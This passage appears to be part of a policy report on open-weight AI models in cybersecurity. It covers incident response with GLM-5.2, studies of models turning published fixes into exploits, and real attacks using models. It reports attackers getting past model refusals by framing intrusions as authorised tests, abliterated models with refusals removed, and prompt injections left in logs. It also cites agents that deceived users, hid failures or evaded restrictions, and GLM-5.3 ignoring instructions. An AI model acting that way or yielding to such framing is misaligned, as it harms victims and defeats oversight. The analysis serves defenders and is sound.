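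GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend largely on what users say they want the help for. This suits investigators, who can state a legitimate purpose, but it stops only attackers who reveal a malicious one. A security team may ask a model what captured exploit code does so that they can block it, and the person who wrote the code may ask the same question to learn why it failed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to find credentials in a log, and a thief could use it the same way on stolen files.

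Defenders were complaining about closed models before Hugging Face's disclosure. One researcher wrote on X that "even asking for a code review" set off Fable's safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that its writer's team later had an experience like Hugging Face's.

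According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3's weights, so the model was presumably running on a hosted service. If so, the example is evidence that some hosted services refuse less than others, but not much evidence about running a model locally. All of these examples are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured how often refusals delay a real defence or for how long.

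Anthropic said in a 30 June statement, quoted by The Stack, that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering Fable's classifiers. A log full of attack commands would almost certainly fail that test. Suiche, of the security start-up Tolmo, found the strictness understandable in a new release and expected developers to relax it over time.

Hugging Face might have avoided some of the refusals if it had applied early enough for vetted access to a closed model, but it would still have had to send the attack data and stolen credentials to another company.

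### How well an open-weight model investigates

Graphistry, which has its own AI harness for investigations, Louie.ai, tested models on 59 security problems. GLM-5.2 solved 28 (47%), according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. This was the best result for an open-weight model and matched some set-ups with closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 (59%) in Louie.ai. The seven-problem difference could be due to chance, and the harness may explain part of it. Graphistry also has an interest in showing that its harness helps.

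Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model Graphistry had tested that it would recommend to people who want a "frontier-like" experience. The model still failed on more than half of the problems. In a real investigation, an analyst would have to check its conclusions, because one overlooked stolen access key can let the intruder back in.

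GLM-5.2 is weaker at judging whether an attack would work. A defender may want to know whether a better version of a failed attack found in a log could succeed, or which of 50 reported flaws to fix first. One way to find out is to try building the exploit in a test environment. GLM-5.2 scores far below the leading closed models on ExploitBench, so its failure to build an exploit is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

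Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds the model less reliable than closed models of similar skill, such as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 would narrow the gap on exploits at about the same hardware cost.

### Hardware and staff

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a computer has to keep all of them in fast memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The memory needed for the parameters is their number times the bytes used to store each one. Rounding them more coarsely takes fewer bytes but can make the model worse. The table assumes Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor with 141 GB of memory.

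| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 1,488 GB | 11 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 744 GB | 6 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 372 GB | 3 |

The processors also need memory for the text the model is working on, so a server with eight H200s is a more realistic minimum for the 8-bit version. CAISI used that version because Z.ai seems to serve it to users, and ran it on cloud servers with H200s and newer Nvidia processors. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that the rounding had not made the model much worse.

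Renting eight H200s at $3 an hour each, an invented but plausible price, would cost $24 an hour, or about $1,700 for a three-day investigation and about $210,000 for a full year. Most defenders would therefore do better to store the weights, practise using the model a few times a year and rent machines only when they need them. However, machines may not be available during an incident. Renting also puts the evidence on another company's hardware, though the defender controls the software that reads it.

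In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether smaller organisations had any chance without an expensive server. Another replied that four "sparks" would run GLM-5.2, presumably meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Four of them have 512 GB in total, enough for the 4-bit version but too little for the 8-bit one. The commenter didn't say how fast the model would run, which matters with 17,000 events to read. GLM-5.3 is slightly larger, and Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, expects it to need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed.

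Staff may be harder to find than hardware. Somebody has to install the model, connect it to the logs through a harness, keep the server secure and recognise a wrong answer. Hugging Face employs people who run large models every day, but a hospital's IT department would have to learn all this during an attack.

Smaller models are much easier to run. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.6 35B needs about 18 GB for its weights at 4-bit precision, which fits on a powerful laptop. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the model regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some security scenarios but is not a drop-in replacement for it. The scenarios seem to involve attacks on sample applications, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model reads logs. Cisco's small security model is another option for sorting alerts.

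### Trusting weights from an unknown training process

A downloaded model can't send out a bank's logs unless the software around it gives it a network connection. An investigator can remove much of the danger by running the model on machines with no internet access and giving it only copies of the evidence. The model's answers could still be wrong. Nobody outside Z.ai can fully check what GLM-5.2 was trained on, and testing can't rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the testers didn't think of. Nobody appears to have shown that a GLM model has such a behaviour.

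There is better evidence of models simply ignoring instructions. Pogorelec reports that Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular recommends testing whether a model stays within its limits before giving it more access or autonomy, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its results. A defender using a model to investigate logs could, for example, check that it leaves the original files alone when told to.

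Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

An intruder can also leave prompt injections in a log for the defender's model to read. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known injections hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed US ones. Hugging Face's intruder left decoys in its log, so a defender should plan for attackers who try to mislead the model.

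There may also be legal problems. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains a suspicion. The US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies on it, according to SiliconANGLE. Defenders who had already downloaded a model would still have it, but a bank's lawyers might forbid staff to use it. A bank that wants a local model should settle the legal questions before it needs the model to investigate a break-in.

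### Who can run one, and who needs a host

A defender can also use an open-weight model without owning the machines, by renting servers or paying a company that hosts the model. The table compares these choices with a closed model.

| Arrangement | Refusals of defensive work | Who else handles the evidence | What can interrupt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Common without vetted access | The developer | The developer or a government |
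| Open-weight model on a host's service | Depends on the host's filters | The host | The host, though another may offer the same model |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Few, with GLM-5.2 | The cloud company stores it | Losing the servers |
| Open-weight model on the defender's own machines | Few, with GLM-5.2 | Nobody | Hardware failure |

Large banks, telephone companies, cloud providers, security companies and the bigger national response teams could realistically run a model of GLM-5.2's size themselves. Many already have secure data centres and analysts on call, and they handle enough incidents to keep both busy. A medium-sized company with a good security team could run one on rented servers if it prepared in advance.

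Most hospitals, town councils, small businesses and volunteer projects will need another organisation to host the model, and they should choose it carefully. Using Z.ai's own service, for example, would send the evidence to a company in China, and any host may add filters that block the same material as a closed developer's filters do. A national response team or an association of hospitals could run one copy for all its members, which would spread the cost and keep the evidence with an organisation they already trust.

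Tarn's web shop would probably do best to hire an incident-response firm that already runs such a model. The shop could ask beforehand whose machines would hold its customers' data, and whether the firm had ever used the model to work through a real attack log.

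## Attacks built from published fixes

Anyone who attacked Tarn's web shop during the 11 days before it updated could have learned how from the fix. The old code trusted the size written in each picture, and the new code checks it. A reader who compares the two versions learns which few lines were wrong and roughly what kind of picture would trigger the flaw, without searching the rest of the program. Developers often add a regression test to a fix to make sure the flaw doesn't return, and the test may contain an input that triggers it.

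Turning a published fix into an attack used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to update. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. (An "N-day" is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched.) They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Some recent attacks came much sooner. Digital Today, drawing on Google's M-Trends 2026 report, says that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. It's unclear whether models helped build either attack.

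Open-source projects are the most exposed because a fix often becomes public before anyone can install it. Tarn's volunteers published their fix and their new version on the same day, but Firefox's developers put each fix into the public source code, test it along with many other changes, and ship them together days or weeks later. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla describes these fixes in the code as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaw. With a closed program such as Windows, attackers normally see the fix only when users can install it, and only in compiled form, which is much harder to read.

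### Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows

In June 2026 Anthropic reported how well six of its models could exploit 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs in web pages. Mozilla had shipped the fixes in February and March. For each flaw, a model received the code change without its regression test, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access.

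Each model first had to write an input that crashed the old engine but not the new one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that ran its own code, which it proved by reading a secret from a file that ordinary JavaScript can't reach. It had three attempts at each stage.

The Windows test covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no source code and worked from the compiled files from before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public notice. To succeed fully, a model had to start as a user with few rights and end with complete control of the machine.

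| Task | Flaws | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the old Firefox engine | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Run code in the old Firefox engine | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Crash the old Windows | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Take full control of the old Windows | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit. No public model managed a full attack on Windows, although Opus 4.8 came close several times but couldn't combine the steps. Anthropic ran the public models with their safeguards off.

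Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released its fixes for these flaws to users a median of 19 days after publishing them in the source code. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

The models also differed in reliability. Anthropic gave three of them 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview produced a crash on every attempt for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. As with scanning for flaws, paying for more attempts can make up for using a weaker model if that model succeeds occasionally.

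Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the Windows flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of them and took full control with one rated "unlikely". A crash falls far short of an attack, but administrators who use the ratings to decide which fixes can wait should probably trust them less.

Nobody guided the models during their attempts, but Anthropic's staff had chosen the flaws, prepared the files and built the harness, so the tests skipped some of an attacker's preparation. They also left out the later stages of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, whereas the full browser keeps each page in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what hijacked code can reach. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that Firefox's sandbox would have contained similar exploits, so an attacker would need a second flaw to get out. Mozilla's *Behind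 the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a sandbox escape is useful only to someone who has already taken over the page's process.

The Windows exploits work only if the attacker is already running a program on the victim's machine. In either case, the attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### Epoch AI's study of GLM-5.3

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build a complete browser attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarised the results on 30 October in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Such a page could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

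For each Firefox release, the model received simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. It was first told to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and after that it worked without help. It picked out the security fixes from the other changes, even though Mozilla had described them blandly, then chose which flaws to use and combined them. It succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October.

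Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline environment and running early tests. A real attacker could skip some of this, since they wouldn't need to keep the model offline, but they would still have to get a set-up working. The $1,000 is therefore closer to what an attacker would pay for a later exploit than for the first.

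In the attacks on the most recent releases, published fixes gave GLM-5.3 partial control of the browser, but it needed another, unpublished flaw to reach the visitor's files. Cornelißen reports that the model found this flaw by itself in every attempt, so Epoch's result is partly about finding zero-days. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Epoch expects the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it isn't known whether they would still work.

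The same approach failed against Chrome, at a cost of about $100,000. Epoch doesn't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Anthropic's researchers got a Chrome exploit from GLM-5.3-Flash, but they gave it the two flaws to combine, and choosing the right flaws may be much of the difficulty.

A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page while their browsers were vulnerable, and use the stolen logins before those expired. But one exploit can work on many victims, because a given browser release is much the same on every computer.

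Servers vary more, so an exploit may have to be adapted to each one. Hacktron's *php2shell* tested whether five models could adapt a working exploit for already-fixed PHP flaws to a realistic copy of a live website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work locally but failed against the website after more than 20 hours. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the exploit's first stage. The test covered only one exploit and one target, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 is less of a threat when an exploit must be adapted to each victim.

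### Why the two results are hard to compare

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases and Mythos Preview against eight of 18 Firefox flaws, but these results don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model.

| | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows kernel | The whole Firefox browser |
| Who chose the flaws | The researchers | The model |
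| Success | An exploit for one particular fix | One attack on each release |
| Use of an unpublished flaw | No | Yes, against the most recent releases |
| Limit on each attempt in the Firefox test | Three million tokens | 48 hours |

Anthropic's task was harder in one respect, because its models had to build an attack from the fix they were given, whereas GLM-5.3 could use whichever fix was easiest. Epoch's task was harder in a different respect, because the attack had to get through all of Firefox's defences.

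Attackers can choose which fix to exploit, which helps them most when a release contains many. If a model can exploit each fix with probability p, the chance that it can exploit at least one of n fixes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*. If all 167 fixes were visible before release and a model could exploit only 2% of such fixes, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%. This calculation assumes that the fixes are independent, which isn't quite true, and a full attack needs more than one flaw. But it shows that a model could fail on most fixes and still exploit at least one flaw in almost every release of this size.

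Researchers could compare the models properly by giving both the same Firefox releases, the same harness and the same budget.

### What each remedy removes

In a hypothetical case, a browser's developers publish a fix in the source code on day 0, and an attacker uses an AI model to turn it into an exploit by day 2. The developers release the new version on day 10, and most users have installed it by day 25. Between days 2 and 10, users can't protect themselves by updating. Between days 10 and 25, the update is available, but many users haven't installed it yet.

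The table assumes that an exploit is always ready two days after the fix becomes public, and that users take 15 days to update unless the remedy changes that.

| Remedy | When attackers have an exploit and many users lack the fix | Days removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Days 2 to 25 | – |
| Release on day 5 | Days 2 to 20 | 5 |
| Keep the fix private until release on day 10 | Days 12 to 25 | 10 |
| Automatic updates that reach most users within three days | Days 2 to 13 | 12 |
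| All three of these together | Days 7 to 8 | 22 |
| Shorter embargo | Days 2 to 25 | None |
| Early fix for members only | Days 2 to 25 for everyone else | 23 for members, none for others |

Releasing sooner gives developers and customers less time to notice that a fix breaks something. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that companies often test updates themselves to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. Even with weekly releases, which Firefox and Chrome both now have, a fix that becomes public at a random moment in the week waits three and a half days on average for the next release, and five in seven such fixes wait longer than two days. Any further testing adds to the wait.

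**Keeping the fix private** removes the days when users can't protect themselves. But outsiders can't review or test a fix they can't see, and a small project may not have a private place to run its tests. It also prolongs the embargo, which conflicts with the demand for shorter ones. If someone else has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in any 30 days, as in the earlier example about Tarn, ten more days of secrecy carry a risk of about 11%. That still seems better than publishing a fix that anyone with a capable model can read. If the 30-day chance is 10%, the added risk is only about 3%.

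Windows already works roughly this way, but Anthropic's results show its limits. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched version of Windows within 31 minutes of starting work on the compiled files, so hiding the source code doesn't protect users for long once a fix is out. Installing the fix still takes days. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

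**Automatic updates** remove the most days in the example, but a faulty update then reaches almost everyone at once. Spreading the update over several days, as Autopatch does, can catch such faults, but it also gives attackers more time. Many devices can't update this quickly. Xiao and colleagues mention medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance windows or must stay running.

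**A shorter embargo** doesn't change anything after day 0, because it only reduces the risk of rediscovery before then.

Giving members fixes early, as the clearing houses described earlier do, protects them but risks harming everyone else. If a member's copy leaked 30 days before day 0 and attackers took two days to build an exploit, other users would be exposed for 53 days instead of 23.

Servers also have a stopgap in "virtual patching", which means blocking attacks in the network, as Athena's blocking rules do. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) passes on a proposal that open-source projects use it.

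Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, either by rewriting important components in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory mistakes, or by adding defences that block a whole class of exploits. Of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, 97 came from the browser reusing memory it had already released, a mistake that Rust mostly prevents. But rewriting a browser takes years, and the patch gap is already a problem.

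### How Mozilla is changing its fixes

Mozilla has adopted several of these remedies. Since September it has released a new version of Firefox every two weeks instead of every four, with smaller updates in between. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs until most users have the update. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has also gone back to keeping regression tests private until the fix ships.

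Keeping tests private probably helps only a little on its own. Anthropic removed the tests from the fixes it gave its models, and Mythos Preview still found a way to trigger 14 of the 18 flaws. Withholding tests may slow weaker models more.

On 29 October Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley described a further plan to publish the fixes for different layers of defence at different times. A full attack on Firefox normally needs at least two flaws, one to take over the process that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox. Under the plan, an attacker who learned the first flaw from a fix would have to find the second without a similar clue. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs* that Mozilla aims to reduce the overlap between the periods when a fix for each layer is visible but few people have installed it.

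In the example above, the developers could publish the engine fix on day 0 and hold back the sandbox fix until day 25. By then most users would have the engine fix, so an attacker who learned of the sandbox flaw from its fix couldn't combine it with the engine flaw against them. The delay would leave the sandbox flaw open for 25 more days to anyone who already knows about it. Holley says Mozilla doesn't want to slow down repairs for the sake of the scheme. Mozilla hasn't announced a start date, and several parts of its development process would have to change together.

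Staggering wouldn't necessarily have stopped Epoch's attacks on the latest releases, because GLM-5.3 found the missing flaw by itself. Staggering works only if such flaws are hard to find. Mozilla is trying to make them harder to find by searching its own code with the strongest closed models. Since February it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

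Those extra fixes also give attackers more to study. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to build attacks on flaws that more powerful models had found. A model can therefore exploit a flaw it might never have found itself, once a better model finds it and the maintainer publishes the fix. The early access that closed developers give defenders creates a risk whenever a fix becomes public before users can install it. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, since open-weight models are improving and will probably find many of them eventually.

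Mozilla also used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE, but it now publishes an advisory for each. This partly explains the high count for Firefox 159, so comparing it with the totals of older releases would be misleading.

Epoch similarly advises other projects to keep fixes private where possible, ship them quickly, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Small projects may find it difficult even to keep fixes private. Cornelißen writes that in August someone scanned an OCaml maintainer's proposed security fix ten minutes after it appeared.

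### When nobody can watch or withdraw the model

The developer of a closed model could warn Mozilla if it noticed customers building exploits from Firefox's fixes. For the ten days before a software project's release, it could also refuse to analyse the project's most recent changes. No developer appears to offer maintainers such an arrangement, and Z.ai could offer one that covered only people who use its own service.

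Epoch's test suggests that this difference is smaller in practice than it might be. Epoch reached GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and none blocked anything. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

Since nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, maintainers have to plan for it and its successors for as long as their software is in use. Epoch noted that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were due in early November and that its early benchmark results looked stronger in this kind of work, although it did worse than GLM-5.3 in Hacktron's test. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. This delay matters most for routers and phones, which worry Epoch because their updates can take weeks or months. A router that waits half a year for a fix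 may face open-weight models as capable as the best closed ones were on the day the fix came out.

Maintainers can download the same model, though, and test whether it can build an exploit from a fix before they publish it. If GLM-5.3 succeeds within two days, they know to keep the fix private until release. At roughly Epoch's price of $1,000 a run, Mozilla can afford this test but Tarn's volunteers cannot. A failed run would also be only weak evidence that the fix is safe to publish, because an attacker can try again.

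## What attackers have done with open-weight models

Epoch's attacks on Firefox took place in a closed test environment. Real attackers have used open-weight models since at least 2025, but published accounts rarely establish which model was used for which task. A security company that calls an attack "AI-driven" may have found a model's name in the attackers' files, a tool set up to use one, or only activity that looks automated.

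### The recorded cases

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described an early case in which malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands, which it ran to collect documents from infected computers. The model's identity is certain because its name was in the malware's code. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers didn't need to download the model.

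A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the victim's side. ESET had identified the model correctly, but researchers at New York University soon explained that the program was their own prototype, and no criminal had used it.

The clearest misuse of downloaded weights became public in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The agents broke into universities and emergency services and took medical and personal data. Acronis examined the operator's whole set-up, including the exchanges with the models.

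Commercial models helped the operator build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Chinese open-weight models on commercial services also refused, and some lectured the operator on the law. The operator then used abliterated models, which are altered to remove their refusals, and ran them locally. These models were less effective and had too little computing power. They made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could check. They also skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

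The refusals therefore slowed this operator and lowered the quality of the work, but didn't prevent the break-ins. An attacker may no longer need a local machine to use abliterated models, since some companies now sell access to them, including a version of DeepSeek, according to sources linked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026).

The most widely reported case of 2026 is much less certain. On 12 August the Israeli company Dream described a four-day campaign in early July against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight AI agents worked at once, ranking possible routes and trying another when one failed. Dream learned this from an online archive of 1,395 files.

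The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent programs that can run closed models as well as open-weight ones. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. The files showed that they had got past the model's safeguards by calling the intrusion an authorised test, which suggests that it still had its refusal training. It could have been a closed model or an unaltered open-weight one. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* (2026) described the eight agents as "eight open-source AI models", which the evidence doesn't support.

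Outsiders have confirmed part of Dream's account. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry had detected attacks in July that combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw. But Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter. The ministry's mention of manual work is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack was autonomous from start to finish, and a researcher at Semgrep told the two reporters that somebody still had to choose the target and set the goal.

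Dream's next report, on 26 October, described attackers who took over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a management server through newly published PHP flaws. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* says the attackers had Claude Code installed, along with attack tools configured for DeepSeek and Kimi. Palo Alto's researchers verified the tools and the break-ins, so the attack is well established, but the models' part in it is unclear. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and a tool configured for DeepSeek may send its requests to DeepSeek's own service. Dream has no direct evidence that a model wrote the exploit.

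### A closed model in the same role

The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows what a developer can learn when attackers use its service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

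The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, much as the Taiwan attackers later told their unknown model. Claude's refusal training didn't stop them, but Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the organisations. The BOSSAI operator used local models to help steal people's records, so nobody could have intervened in the same way.

| Case | Model | How well the model is known | Known result |
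|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on a hosted service | Established, because the code names it | Unclear |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | Altered models on the operator's machines | Established by one company's examination | Stolen medical and personal data |
| Firewalls, October 2026 | Perhaps Claude, DeepSeek or Kimi | The tools are established, their role only supposed | 25 systems taken over |
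| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Any open-weight model is only supposed | 85 accounts, over 2,500 records |
| Espionage, 2025 | Claude | Established by the developer's own records | A few intrusions |

None of these cases shows an attacker using GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model whose weights were public in October. The Ukrainian malware, the Taiwan campaign and the espionage campaign all came before it.

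Attackers also haven't needed a model that can build difficult exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the campaigns observed up to that point relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Their article appeared before the firewall attacks, in which the exploit was hard to build. Attackers who rely on old weaknesses can use a less capable model. A free, private one that complies with their requests may suit them better than a more capable one that refuses.

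Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft regularly publish threat reports, but these are most detailed about misuse of the companies' own services, where they can read the requests. A list drawn from these reports will therefore overrepresent closed models. Google did describe the Ukrainian malware in 2025, after finding it on infected machines.

### Black October

Black October began with five disclosures between 16 and 23 October 2026. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up what happened to each:

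| What was disclosed | Fix or containment | Attacks before that date | Attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell | 21 October | One attempt recorded on 17 October, with more just before the announcement | Widespread attempts, with few confirmed break-ins |
| A flaw in Brotli, a decompression library that the server software Node.js uses | 21 October | None reported | On CISA's list of exploited flaws, but few details |
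| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | None reported | Criminals installed coin-mining and proxy software |
| A flaw in GitLab, which hosts source code | 21 October | None reported | None reported, though attackers tried to use an earlier GitLab flaw |
| Eight weak signing keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | Chrome blocked them within two hours on 17 October | None reported | None reported |

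The PHP flaws worried people most because PHP runs about 70% of websites. According to The Vanguard USA, which drew on WIRED's reporting, researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws and had exploits by early August. They used their own expertise and closed models that OpenAI supplied through Patch the Planet. Some of the underlying mistakes had been known since 2024, but people had judged them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI tools.

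Calif found the flaws under a programme meant for defenders, and the maintainers had a fix ready. But the details leaked hours before the planned release, and Amazon had recorded an attack attempt four days earlier. Nobody knows how that attacker got the details. They could have come from a leak or from another independent discovery, which Wiz and OpenAI had shown to be possible.

Responding to the flaws was disruptive even where nobody broke in. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, and later millions. The number of exposed machines fell by 67% within a week, according to Wiz, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws, and was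 still investigating 354 of them on 28 October.

Much of the delay was due to those products. Palo Alto's customers may not have known that their firewalls ran PHP. Alpine Linux, a volunteer project whose GitLab server was attacked on 20 and 21 October, first installed the wrong version. It then installed a version that should have been safe, but GitLab had put the fix in its own copy of the programming language Ruby, and Alpine used a standard copy. Alpine found no evidence that the attackers had got in but rebuilt the server anyway.

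The attacks on Plex started a day after a researcher published a write-up on 16 October and more than two months after the fix came out, so the attackers did not need a leak.

None of the finders who have described their tools credits an open-weight model with any of the five discoveries. Open-weight models also did badly when Hacktron asked them to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. They could still have helped attackers scan for exposed servers or write scripts, but there's no published evidence of how much. Black October is therefore better evidence of the effects of strong models on software in general than of the effects of publishing weights.

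### CVE counts

The number of published software flaws, known as CVEs, has risen sharply. There were about 48,000 in 2025. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) cites a forecast of about 66,000 in 2026, or 181 a day, from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST raised its forecast at mid-year, after the volume ran 46% above its February prediction.

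FIRST gives three causes for the rise in CVEs: people are finding more flaws with AI, security advisories on GitHub rose 449% in a year, and VulnCheck, which assigns CVEs when nobody else will, increased its output by more than 3,000% as it worked through a backlog of older flaws that had no CVE. Clearing the backlog raises the count without adding danger, since those flaws already existed.

New discoveries can also mean that software is getting safer. Suppose Tarn contains ten old flaws. In 2025 nobody looks for them, so Tarn has no CVEs. In 2026 the volunteers scan their code and fix eight. Tarn now has eight CVEs, but anyone who installs the update has only two of the flaws left.

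OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel will probably have this effect on a larger scale. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of 2,300 candidate flaws. Its unreleased model then built 948 working exploits, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the kernel's maintainers, starting with the worst. Other contributors were also looking for flaws of this type, and fixed more than 100 during the ten days of the search.

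A fix protects a system only once it is installed. Hackaday also describes a kernel flaw, reported by a researcher at Anthropic, that an attacker could use remotely without logging in. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw scanning that seemed to be looking for them. By 6 November nobody had reported mass attacks.

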